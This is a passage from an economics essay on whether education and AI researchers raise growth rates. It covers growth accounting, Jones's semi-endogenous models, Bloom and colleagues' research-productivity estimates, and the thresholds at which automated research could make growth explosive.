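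The traditional formula also multiplies skill by labour's share of income, which fell to a record low of 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). As that share falls, the same improvement in skill accounts for less growth, even if workers and schools are unchanged. Fernald and Jones's version avoids this problem because it does not multiply by labour's share.

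Economists have also debated how much human capital explains the income gap between rich and poor countries. Benjamin Jones argued in 2014 that standard accounts understate human capital because they treat workers of different skill as interchangeable, when no number of untrained people can do a surgeon's job. Allowing for this, he found that human capital might account for much or even all of the gap. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri also found a large role for human capital that year, by letting the quality of education differ between countries as well as the number of years.

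Pay and worker numbers imply that skilled workers are much more productive relative to unskilled ones in rich countries than in poor ones. Benjamin Jones attributed the whole difference to the workers themselves. Francesco Caselli and Antonio Ciccone replied in 2019 that it could equally come from technology or institutions that make skilled work more productive, in which case it would not support a larger role for human capital. Their objection seems right, since pay and worker numbers alone cannot show whether a surgeon is better trained or has a better hospital. But it does not prove that the traditional estimates are correct.

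### Better researchers hidden among the ideas

These breakdowns include only the human capital of people who produce goods and services. They count researchers by number alone, and Jones assumes that researchers' education stays constant. If researchers did become more skilled, the growth from their extra ideas would still be in the total, but the breakdowns would attribute it to the growing number of researchers.

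We can calculate the size of this hidden contribution from Fernald and Jones's figures. Between 1950 and 2007, the stock of ideas grew by 1.61 percent a year and the number of researchers by 4.2 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.38, which is λ/β in the formula for balanced growth.

Suppose researchers also became 0.5 percent more skilled every year, in line with Jones's figure for the workforce as a whole. Research effort then grew by 4.7 percent a year while ideas still grew by only 1.61 percent, so the ratio of idea growth to effort growth falls to 0.34. Of the 1.61 points, better researchers account for 0.17 and additional researchers for 1.44. Together with the 0.4 points from ordinary work, rising skill then contributes almost 0.6 of the 2 points of growth, or nearly 30 percent instead of about 20.

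The true figure for researchers could be higher or lower than 0.5 percent. The table shows how the results change, with λ set to 1 in the third column.

| Yearly growth in researcher skill | λ/β | β | Points added to growth of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5% | 0.44 | 2.3 | −0.22 |
| 0% | 0.38 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.34 | 2.9 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 3.2 | 0.31 |

Researchers probably improved by less than the workforce did. Most of the increase in American schooling came from people finishing high school or going to college when they would once have left school early, while people who became researchers had usually gone to college already. The number of researchers also grew so fast that laboratories may have had to hire less able people, and the burden of knowledge may have used up some of researchers' extra training. But researchers' skill may have risen in ways that years of schooling do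 not capture, for example because talented women gained access to scientific careers.

Better allocation of workers could matter more than any of this. Fernald and Jones attribute the whole remainder to ideas. If 0.3 percentage points of it came from better allocation, as Jones supposes, ideas grew by 1.31 percent a year, and the ratio is 0.31 even if researchers' skill never changed. If their skill also grew by 0.5 percent a year, the ratio is 0.28.

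The differences are small in the historical record because human skill rises slowly, but they would be larger if researchers improved quickly. If the quality of AI researchers rose by 10 percent a year and their number stayed fixed, ideas would eventually grow by 3.8 percent a year with a ratio of 0.38 and by 2.8 percent with a ratio of 0.28.

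## Whether more education raised growth rates

Growth accounting cannot show whether education's contribution to American growth is permanent or will end soon after schooling stops rising, because the two cases look alike while schooling is still rising.

Lucas's equation and Mincer's formula give different results once schooling levels off. Suppose a workforce averages 7 years of schooling, gains a year per decade for 60 years, and then stays at 13. With 70-year lives, the share of life spent studying rises from 10 to about 19 percent. The table shows skill under Lucas's equation, with δ at 0.05, and under Mincer's formula, with a return of 6 percent.

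| Yearly growth of skill | Before the rise | During the rise | After the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas | 0.5% | climbs from 0.5% to 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Mincer | 0 | 0.6% | 0 |

Most of the American record falls in the middle column, so economists have to distinguish a rise of 0.4 points over 60 years from no rise.

### A forecast made in 1929

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, argued that since the American growth rate has shown no large lasting changes, either the quantities that affect it have barely changed or their changes have cancelled out.

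Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of American income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast misses by only about 5 percent.

Whether this counts against Lucas depends on how much growth one attributes to learning. Average schooling rose by about five years between 1929 and 1987. If learning drove all growth, and 7 years of schooling produced growth of 1.75 percent a year, each extra year of schooling would add 0.25 percentage points to annual growth. Americans in 1987 would have been over 40 percent richer than the forecast. If learning contributed only the 0.5 percent a year in the table, they would have been about 11 percent richer. One deep recession could hide much of the difference between 11 and 5 percent.

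The test is therefore strong evidence against the view that learning alone drives growth, but weak evidence against a smaller growth effect. Jones notes that growth rose slightly in the second half of the twentieth century. The test is much stronger evidence against models like Romer's, because the number of researchers grew far more than schooling did.

### Comparing countries

Schooling differs more between countries than it has changed within the United States, so comparing countries might give a clearer answer. In 1994 Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel published a study of 78 countries using data from 1965 to 1985. After allowing for investment and the growth of the workforce, they found that countries where schooling had risen faster did not grow faster. Lant Pritchett found much the same in a 2001 study of about 90 countries from 1960 to the mid-1980s.

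These results are hard to explain under either theory, since even a level effect should speed up growth while schooling is rising. Pritchett suggested that some countries' schools taught very little, that others produced graduates faster than employers needed them, and that bad institutions sometimes drew educated people into work that paid well but added nothing to output.

Alan Krueger and Mikael Lindahl, also writing in 2001, offered a simpler explanation based on errors in the schooling data. Countries run censuses irregularly and change their definitions, so estimates of average schooling are inaccurate. Suppose the typical error is 0.7 years and average schooling typically differs between countries by 3 years. About 95 percent of the measured variation in levels is then real. But if the change over 20 years typically differs between countries by only 1 year, errors at the start and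 end of the period make up half of the measured variation in changes. A regression on those changes then finds only half the true effect.

Krueger and Lindahl compared two sets of schooling estimates and concluded that only about a fifth of the variation in the schooling changes Benhabib and Spiegel used was real, and the rest was measurement error. After correcting for this error, they found that an extra year of schooling raised national income by at least as large a percentage as it raises an individual's pay. Pritchett had also tried to correct for measurement error and still found no effect, so the question is not entirely settled. But Krueger and Lindahl's result is easier to reconcile with the evidence on wages, and it fits a level effect.

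Benhabib and Spiegel had a second finding that looks more like a growth effect. Countries with more schooling at the start of the period had faster productivity growth afterwards. They explained it with an idea that Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps had proposed in 1966. Educated people are quicker to adopt technology that already exists, as when better-educated farmers are the first to try a new seed. In Nelson and Phelps's model, a country's technology, A, follows the best available technology, T:

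growth rate of A = Φ(h) × (T − A)/A

Here Φ(h) is the speed of adoption, which rises with skill, and (T − A)/A is the remaining gap. A country far behind grows quickly if its people can use what others have invented. As it catches up, it has less left to adopt, and in the long run A grows as fast as T.

For example, suppose T grows by 2 percent a year and Φ is 0.02. The country settles at half the best available level and also grows by 2 percent a year. If better education doubles Φ to 0.04, growth jumps to 4 percent, then falls to about 2.5 percent after 20 years and 2.1 percent after 50. The country ends up a third richer than it would have been. So education has a level effect here, but anyone with only the first 20 years of data would see a country with more schooling growing faster by an average of about one percentage point a year.

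Krueger and Lindahl doubted even this pattern. Benhabib and Spiegel had assumed that the effect of schooling is linear and the same in every country. When Krueger and Lindahl dropped either assumption, initial schooling had little effect on growth in the average country.

Growth can also cause schooling. A student gives up pay now for higher pay later, and later pay is worth more where wages are rising fast. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a 10 percent raise lasting 40 years is worth about two years of today's pay if wages grow by 1 percent a year, and about 2.8 years if they grow by 3 percent. Families who expect rapid growth therefore have good reason to keep their children in school. Schooling will then be correlated with later growth across countries, even if schooling did nothing to produce that growth.

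In a 2000 paper, Mark Bils and Peter Klenow estimated how much of the relationship between schooling and growth across countries comes from schooling raising growth. They built a model in which each generation learns partly from the skill of its elders, and set its parameters using evidence on how schooling and experience affect pay. They found that the effect of schooling on growth explained less than a third of the relationship between 1960 and 1990. Much of the rest could come from reverse causation, or from good government and other conditions that raise both schooling and growth.

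A θ of 1 implies lasting differences in growth between countries, and Jones cites their work as evidence against such differences. The United States had unusually high schooling for much of the twentieth century, yet it did not consistently grow faster than other rich countries.

International comparisons therefore support a level effect of roughly the size that wages imply. They are less informative about growth at the frontier, because most countries get most of their ideas from abroad, so differences in their growth mainly reflect how quickly they catch up.

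### Counting effective researchers

Education might still raise growth at the frontier by improving the people who find new ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers. If β were 0, as in Romer's model, this ratio would stay constant.

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, American research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall came from research effort rising without a matching rise in growth, and slower growth contributed less than a factor of two. On these figures, the economy has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

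To find the number of effective researchers, Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college. If these men earn $100,000 on average, a laboratory that spends $10 million counts as 100 effective researchers, even if it spends part of the money on equipment.

Dividing research spending by the average graduate wage removes any improvement that researchers share with other graduates. Suppose every graduate becomes 10 percent more skilled and earns 10 percent more. The laboratory now spends $11 million on the same staff, but the average graduate earns $110,000, so the laboratory still counts as 100 effective researchers. If only the laboratory's staff improve and their pay rises to match, it counts as 110. The measure captures changes in researchers' quality only relative to other graduates, and only when pay reflects them. If an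 AI system became a better researcher at the same price, the measure would not include the improvement.

The method does have an advantage when laboratories expand by hiring less talented people at lower pay, because it gives each new recruit less weight. So Bloom and colleagues can reject the idea that research productivity fell merely because the extra researchers were less talented, as long as they were also paid less.

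But leaving out a shared improvement in skill makes the estimate of β too low, as it does in growth accounts that include only the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the whole economy, which is the source of the rounder figure of 3. If graduates' skill also rose by 0.5 percent a year, β would be about 3.7.

The estimates may also be biased in the other direction. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, so graduates' average wage rises by less than the wage for a given level of talent. Dividing research spending by that average then exaggerates the growth of research effort. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculations using income per person instead of graduates' pay and got similar results.

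They also estimated β for particular technologies and for publicly traded firms. The table gives ranges because they measured the research on each crop, and the growth of each firm, in more than one way.

| | β |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Publicly traded firms | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Cotton yields | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3.4 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 |

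Only one measure of cotton research gives a β below 0, which would mean proportional gains became easier. All these estimates use a λ of 1. With a λ of 0.75, research productivity in the whole economy still falls by 4.1 percent a year, which implies a β of about 2.6.

The range matters because β determines how long the extra growth from a level effect takes to fade. Jones considers an economy whose ideas are growing by 2 percent a year when its long-run rate is 1 percent. Growth takes 14 years to fall halfway back to that rate if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and 203 years if β is 0.2, as for chips. In a field like chips, a better research workforce could therefore speed up progress for more than two centuries, though not permanently.

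One objection is that the answer depends on how one measures progress. According to an essay in an OECD book, American corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year between 1980 and 2008, while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. By that measure ideas did not become harder to find, but percentage growth slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 percent a year because the same 1.5 bushels was added to a larger yield.

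Both descriptions are correct. In the notation used here, they correspond to a β of 1, which is still high enough to make growth fade. The essay's figures cast some doubt on the much higher estimates for corn, which depend on counting only research aimed at raising yields.

### Do new products keep research productive?

Some economists accept that research effort has soared but think constant effort could sustain growth. In their Schumpeterian models, a larger economy makes more kinds of products, and each kind needs its own researchers. If the numbers of researchers and products both double, each product improves as fast as before. Growth then depends on the share of resources that goes to research, so a country that permanently raises this share grows permanently faster.

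*Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (Ha and Howitt, 2006) provides the strongest evidence for this view. Growth in the number of researchers in the United States and the other leading industrial countries slowed more than threefold after 1953. If β is above 0, American productivity growth should have shown a trend as a result, but it had no significant trend up to 2000. Research spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of American output from 1957 to 2000, as Schumpeterian models require.

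Ha and Howitt also tested for cointegration. Two series are cointegrated if each drifts over time but some combination of them keeps returning to the same level, like prices in two towns that trade. If β is above 0, productivity and research effort should be cointegrated. Ha and Howitt found no sign of this, but did find the stable research share that Schumpeterian models predict. Semi-endogenous models also predict a slowdown in productivity growth that had not happened by 2000.

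They acknowledged that failing to find a relationship does not prove there is none, and that 50 years might be too short if research takes a long time to affect productivity. Slow adjustment is a more plausible explanation when β is low. At a β of 3, growth should respond substantially within a couple of decades, so their evidence is hard to reconcile with that value unless the research data are wrong.

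Other tests gave similar results. Madsen (2008), in *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, used long historical records from 21 rich countries. Changes over time mostly supported the Schumpeterian models, but differences between countries supported them less. Saunoris and Payne, in *An Empirical Note on R&D Growth Models with Regional Implications*, found that American research spending rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from 1960 to 2007. They estimated β/λ at about −0.5, with a standard error of 1.2, so values from zero to nearly 2 would also fit.

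The later work favours semi-endogenous growth. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed 17 studies and found flaws in all of them. Some used patents to measure ideas, but the growth of American patents from 1980 to 2014 implies that output per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year, and it grew by only 1.6 percent. Others filled gaps in the data on researchers by interpolating between the years they had, which can hide a real relationship between researchers and productivity.

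Herzer also showed that the statistical tests are fragile. The share of American workers doing research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, yet a common test with its usual settings classifies that share as fluctuating around a fixed level. When Herzer let the test account for more past years, the result reversed. Schumpeterian models require a constant research share when growth is constant, so such mistakes would favour them.

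Herzer then ran new tests on the United States and 19 other rich countries from 1980 to 2014, using researcher counts in which no missing values had been filled in, and found strong support for semi-endogenous growth. Peter Kruse-Andersen reached the same conclusion in 2023 from American data for 1953 to 2014. American growth also slowed from about 2003, just after Ha and Howitt's data end. They had faulted semi-endogenous models for predicting such a slowdown, but this one could have other causes.

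Bloom and colleagues' evidence on individual firms and products seems more persuasive than any of the tests on national totals. If new products were absorbing the extra researchers, research productivity within each product should have held steady, but it fell for nearly every product they examined. Among 469 firms they followed across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average and research productivity fell by a factor of 9. Research productivity stayed roughly constant at only about 4 percent of the firms.

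Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one alternative to their conclusion, that all the extra research might have gone into improving existing products while a constant number of researchers kept inventing new ones as fast as before. They think this unlikely because nobody has explained why a growing population would assign its researchers that way.

Even if the Schumpeterian models are right, more education would not necessarily raise growth. In Ha and Howitt's model, the number of products can rise with the total skill of the workforce. If it does, and researchers improve as fast as everyone else, their extra skill spreads over proportionally more products, so each product improves no faster. A better-educated country would grow permanently faster only if education led it to devote a larger share of its resources to research.

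### Growth without the extra schooling

None of these tests shows what would have happened if American schooling had stayed at its 1900 level, which by Jones's figures averaged about 4 years. If education affected growth only by making ordinary workers more skilled, growth since 1950 with schooling held at that level would have been about 1.5 percent a year instead of 2, and just as steady.

The loss could have been much larger, because a country where most people leave school after four years would struggle to find 23 times as many researchers. Growth accounting counts the rising share of people in research separately from education, although many of those researchers could not have done the work without their schooling. In Fernald and Jones's breakdown, education contributes 0.4 percentage points a year and research intensity 1.2. If the research share could not have risen at all without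 more schooling, growth would have been only about 0.4 percent a year. That assumption is extreme, since a small elite could have supplied some of the extra researchers, but the data don't show how many.

Alternatively, education may have raised the growth rate while something else lowered it by as much. Jones allowed for this in 1995, and Lucas's suggestion that people need ever more schooling to absorb new technology is one version of it. Without the extra schooling, growth would then have fallen decade after decade. A straight line fits this history and one in which education had only a level effect equally well.

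To tell these histories apart, economists would need a second frontier economy that kept inventing after it stopped educating its people. No such country exists, because ideas and researchers cross borders. Ha and Howitt report that the American college-age population shrank by more than a fifth between 1980 and 2000, and that fewer students enrolled in engineering. The number of American researchers still rose in the late 1990s, probably because scientists and engineers came from countries such as China and India, many of them educated at another country's expense.

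## Which assumptions about human learning AI would break

Human skill rises slowly, and people's discoveries have done little to make the next generation learn faster. Growth models with human researchers assume both. AI researchers would change only some of those models' assumptions. Writing learning and research as a pair of equations shows which changes could make growth explosive.

### One condition for explosive growth

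The first equation is Jones's equation for skill, with constant study time and no forgetting, plus a term for the feedback from ideas:

dh/dt = c·h^θ·A^χ

The second is the idea production function with a fixed number of researchers, so that research effort changes only when their skill does:

growth rate of A = h^λ × A^(−β)

This pair of equations combines the models discussed so far and is not a result from any one of them. Dividing the first equation by h gives the growth rate of skill, c·h^(θ−1)·A^χ. A 1 percent rise in skill raises the growth rate of ideas by λ percent but lowers that of skill by 1 − θ percent. A 1 percent rise in ideas raises the growth rate of skill by χ percent but lowers that of ideas by β percent.

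To see which forces win, suppose that ideas grow at a constant rate. Then h^λ must grow exactly as fast as A^β, so A is proportional to h^(λ/β). Substituting this into the growth rate of skill makes it proportional to

h^(θ − 1 + λχ/β)

If the exponent is above zero, skill grows faster the more of it there is. For θ up to 1, growth is therefore explosive when

λχ > β(1 − θ)

In an actual explosion, both growth rates rise together, and ideas lag slightly behind the ratio assumed here. The full solution still has the same threshold.

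If θ is 1, as Lucas assumed, the right-hand side is zero and any positive χ is enough. If θ is below 1, the feedback, χ, must exceed a positive threshold. With λ at 1 and β at 3, that threshold is 1.5 when θ is 0.5 and 0.3 when θ is 0.9. Lowering β to 0.2, which Jones estimates for computer chips, reduces the threshold to 0.1 when θ is 0.5.

Passing the threshold does not necessarily produce fast growth soon. The table starts with ideas growing by 1 percent a year and with skill and ideas already in their long-run relationship, again with λ at 1 and β at 3.

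| θ | χ | Growth of ideas after 100 years | Ideas become infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75% | never |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0% | never |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5% | 300 years |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1% | 1,000 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0% | 200 years |

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the same logic for AI research. They draw AI progress as a network of feedback loops and multiply the responses around each loop, where a response is the percentage change in one quantity after a 1 percent change in another. In the notation used here, their test is

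(λ/β) × χ/(1 − θ) > 1

The first factor is the return to research. The second is how much a 1 percent rise in ideas eventually raises researchers' skill, if skill also decays as it does in Jones's equation. Rearranging the test gives the condition above.

### What steady growth implies about people

Since American growth has been roughly steady, the feedback between human skill and ideas is probably either below the threshold or only slightly above it. That still leaves a wide range of values, because if β is 3 and θ is 0.5, χ could be anything up to 1.5 without causing acceleration.

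Pay gives a rough check on χ. By Fernald and Jones's figures, the stock of ideas grew about 2.5-fold between 1950 and 2007. If χ were 1, a year of school would have added about 2.5 times as much to a student's skill in 2007 as to an equally skilled student's in 1950, and we would expect graduates' pay advantage to have climbed decade after decade. Instead, it rose for only about two decades, and growing demand for graduates may explain that rise. This suggests that χ is well below 1 for people, and the burden of knowledge could even make it negative.

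Limits on schooling may also explain steady growth. Suppose people learn by Lucas's equation, with θ at 1, but every generation starts from the same point and studies for 20 years. If each year of study adds 6 percent to a student's skill, a 1 percent rise in the stock of ideas raises a graduate's skill by only 1.2 × χ percent. To outweigh a β of 3, χ would have to exceed 2.5. The required χ falls as lessons become more effective, but extremely slowly. With χ at 0.1, lessons would have to become 25 times as effective before growth began to accelerate, which would require the stock of ideas to grow about 95 trillion-fold.

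A century of steady growth is consistent with a small χ for humans, a θ well below 1, or a stronger feedback that short lives have limited. Only in the third case would the feedback get stronger just because the learner no longer had to leave school.

### How AI systems learn differently

The table lists six assumptions about human learning and what happens to each when the researcher is an AI system. The last column shows whether the change affects the level of skill and ideas, their growth rate, or the exponent that determines whether growth is explosive.

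| Human case | AI case | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Skill dies with its owner | A saved model keeps its skill | Level, or growth rate if θ is 1 |
| Each person starts from the beginning | Often still true, but training takes months | Growth rate |
| Nobody can copy a skilled person | Copying is cheap, running the copies is not | Level, if computing power is fixed |
| People can study for only so long | Training can grow with computing power | Growth rate, while computing power grows |
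| The brain stays the same size | Developers can build larger models | Possibly the exponent |
| Ideas barely speed up learning | Better methods make training much cheaper | Exponent |

AI models don't lose their skills through death, but this matters less than one might expect. In Growiec's model, unskilled newborns dilute average skill at the birth rate, say 1.5 percent a year. Removing that loss permanently speeds up growth if θ is 1, but only raises the eventual level of skill if θ is lower. AI developers also replace their models every few months because newer ones are better, so they gain little from a model that keeps its skills indefinitely.

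AI systems are more like people in having to start again. Developers often train a major new model from scratch, so what passes from one generation to the next is mostly better methods. A model can also pass on some skill directly, by adjusting its own internal settings through further training or by writing lessons for its successor. Such lessons would provide the link between generations that Jones doubted for people, in which a better teacher produces a student who learns more per hour. The research organisation Forethought argues in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* that models will come to depend on this link. Today they learn from human writing and experts, but a model that surpasses people will have nobody better to learn from and must produce its own material. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it.

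The time each generation takes, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is separate from how much each generation learns. If the generation time falls from 30 years to six months, the same series of improvements happens 60 times as fast, but the exponent doesn't change.

The equations also treat learning as continuous, whereas AI researchers would improve in generations that each take time. Suppose each generation adds the square of its own level to that level. Starting from 2, the series runs 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. A continuous equation with this kind of squared growth reaches infinity in finite time. The series never does if generation time is fixed, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date. It could reach infinity in finite time only if generation times shrank towards zero fast enough. In an example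 Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double computing speed in two years, then in one, then in half a year, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can approach zero, so growth that keeps accelerating without reaching infinity is the more realistic form of explosion.

The need to retrain AI models would slow a software intelligence explosion considerably, but Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that progress could still accelerate. In its spreadsheet model, the explosion takes about three times as long if training runs initially last 100 days, and about twice as long if they initially last 30.

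The most obvious difference between people and AI is that AI can be copied. A university has to teach every physicist separately, but a developer can train a model once and run many copies of it. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds that developers can copy only their best model, while employers have to hire from the whole range of human talent.

Each copy still needs a computer to run on. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This one-time doubling of research effort would have only a level effect if β is above 0. Copying adds to growth year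 after year only if people keep building chips. The chips' total computing power has recently doubled about every ten months.

Choosing whom to copy might also improve the return to research. Trammell and Korinek cite Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that average ability fell as more people became researchers. They estimate that λ/β would be about 3/5 instead of 1/3 without that decline. But copies of one model may pursue the same ideas, which would lower λ. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* attributes the possible delay to limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

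Training can also expand in a way that schooling cannot. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, reports that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every six months for 15 years. Those 30 doublings amount to a billion-fold increase, whereas American schooling did not quite double in 70 years. But chips became only about twice as efficient every two years, so developers had to increase their spending eightfold every two years. Like the long rise in schooling, this expansion can sustain growth for years and then end.

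A larger model also differs from a larger team of researchers. Trammell and Korinek point out that human research grows by adding brains, which can communicate with each other only slowly. One large system might waste less effort, which would raise λ. It might also consider combinations of ideas too large for any person to hold in mind, which would lower β. Both changes would make explosive growth easier to achieve. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a rough intuition that a brain twice as large might be four times as valuable, but warn that this could be naive.

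AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn a comparable skill. Trammell and Korinek suppose they need about ten thousand times as many. Since the data needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year, Trammell and Korinek think AI could catch up with people in one or two decades.

The last row of the table matters most. A better way to teach calculus helps students a little, but a better training algorithm makes every later model cheaper to train. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. No improvement in the history of schooling has been nearly as large. The figure alone does not measure χ, though, because training an old model more cheaply is easier than training a better one at the same cost.

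In a simple case Ord describes, AI labour equals computing power times A, the efficiency of AI software. A 1 percent rise in efficiency then provides 1 percent more research labour from the same chips, so χ/(1 − θ) equals 1 and growth is explosive if λ is greater than β. An economy-wide β of 3 is far too high to meet this condition, though a β of 0.2 would easily be low enough. The result therefore depends on how quickly ideas about AI software in particular get harder to find. Ord notes that this model describes an explosion of efficiency, not of intelligence, and he treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

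### What AI leaves in place

A better researcher does not make the remaining problems easier. Apart from the possible gain from very large models, β depends on the subject and applies equally to AI and human researchers.

Computing power is also a rival input, in Romer's sense. A trained model resembles a design, which anyone can copy, but a chip running one experiment cannot run another at the same time. If a laboratory gets ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of the researchers may have to wait. Cunningham and colleagues list experiments, the computing power for running AI researchers, training data and human labour as possible bottlenecks. If any of these is essential and grows slowly, the feedback weakens as AI improves, even if it was strong enough at first.

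AI might also improve only some of the steps that matter. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing power, 50 for each of two processes, and AI researchers can improve only the second. Even if they reduced the second process's computing needs to zero, training would still take 50 units, so it would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so it might become very good at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at most other work.

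Tasks that only people can do are weak links of the same kind. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could rise if machines did the other tasks in unlimited amounts. If people still had to do a tenth of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, output could rise 100-fold. If people had to do a quarter of the tasks and the elasticity were a third, output could rise eightfold. These are level effects, but if they came within a decade, they would be far larger than any effect education has had.

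### Jones's threshold for automated research

Jones asks what happens when machines take over a growing share of research tasks. Call that share a. Leaving out a constant, Jones's equation for ideas becomes

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × K^a × R^(1−a)

where K is the machines used in research and R is the number of human researchers. Goods still require human labour, so output is proportional to A times the number of workers. In the long run machines grow as fast as output, so each 1 percent rise in ideas also brings 1 percent more machines. This adds a to the exponent on A. If the population grows at the rate n, ideas grow in the long run at

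n/(β − a)

As a approaches β, the growth rate rises without limit, and once a reaches β, growth is explosive. In Jones's example, β is 2/3, so growth explodes when machines do two thirds of research tasks. The table shows yearly growth in ideas when the population grows by 1 percent a year.

| Share of research tasks automated | β = 2/3 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 0.33% |
| One third | 3% | 0.38% |
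| One half | 6% | 0.40% |
| Two thirds | explosive | 0.43% |
| All | explosive | 0.50% |

The share cannot exceed 1, so the threshold cannot be met with Jones's economy-wide β of 3. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion about research alone. If λ/β is 1/3, full automation raises long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, although growth could be much faster for a time while investment in research rose sharply.

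Explosive growth is easier to reach if machines also produce the goods, because more ideas then mean more output, which buys more machines, which produce still more output. If α is the exponent on machines in the production of goods, a 1 percent rise in ideas eventually brings 1/(1 − α) percent more machines. With machines doing all the research, growth is explosive if λ/(1 − α) exceeds β. With λ at 1 and β at 3, α must be more than 2/3. It is about 1/3 today, but Trammell and Korinek think full automation could raise it to about 0.95, since natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income. So when β is 3, automating research alone would not make growth explosive, but automating the production of goods as well could.

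Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied progress on two computer-vision tasks and found that AI research uses notably more capital than traditional research. AI research should therefore respond more strongly to investment, but heavy spending on computers does not mean that computers are doing the researchers' work.

### A century of better research tools

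Jones raised the main historical objection to the argument that automating research would accelerate growth. Research has been partly automated for a hundred years or more, with tools such as computers, lasers, DNA sequencers and the internet, yet American growth has not accelerated.

The strength of this objection depends on β. In the table, raising the automated share from a third to a half doubles growth from 3 to 6 percent if β is 2/3, which would have been obvious. If β is 3, it adds about 0.03 percentage points, which is too little to detect. The objection is therefore strong against the version in which partial automation sets off an explosion, but has little bearing on the version in which it does not.

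Jones acknowledges that growth might have slowed without the new tools. Two other explanations concern the tasks left to people. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones suggest that tasks are weak links, so progress depends on the slowest ones. For example, a sequencer reads DNA very quickly, but someone still has to decide what to look for.

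All these explanations fit a world in which people remain essential, so they tell us little about one in which people are not. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) grants that earlier technologies had feedback loops too, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. But it argues that AI differs because it would do a growing share of the work of producing its successor. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that labour is essential to growth and is the one major input that people cannot increase by reinvesting output. Electricity and computers made workers more productive without removing this limit, but AI that could replace workers would remove it.

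That reply seems right for AI that can do all of a researcher's work, but it is less convincing for AI that does 90 percent of it, which may be more like the sequencer than the scientist.

In a much older precedent, labour did grow with output, because more food led to more people. According to *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), the human population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

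### How strong is the case overall?

Erdil and Besiroglu weigh three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections. They call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, whether or not the rate keeps rising. Their first argument is the loop between ideas, output and machines. The second requires no new ideas. They estimate that running an AI system with the computing power of a brain would require about $15,000 of chips and electricity. At that price, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could build AI workers fast enough for growth to pass 30 percent. It could not do so if the price were ten times higher, as a higher estimate of the brain's computing power implies. The third argument is that automating most tasks within a few years would produce very fast growth, even if only temporarily.

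They consider it unlikely that regulation, shortages of land or energy, slow automation, unreliable AI or faulty statistics would prevent explosive growth. They think four other obstacles are very unlikely to prevent it: research being harder than expected, people preferring goods made by other people, the poor record of earlier technologies, and the limits of physics. On regulation, they note that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smuggling defeated the bans.

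If nine obstacles each had an independent 10 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be only a 39 percent chance that none of them did. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the obstacles are related, so the combined risk is smaller than this calculation suggests. For example, if intelligence turns out to be very good at solving problems, it would help with most of the obstacles at once. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all human work.

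Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities, but they are confident that automating production would greatly speed up growth and much less sure that automating research alone would. They support the case for an explosion with the possible advantages of AI researchers that are large or copied, and with evidence that returns to research diminish slowly in hardware and software. They also give three reasons for doubt, each a limit that more researchers might not overcome.

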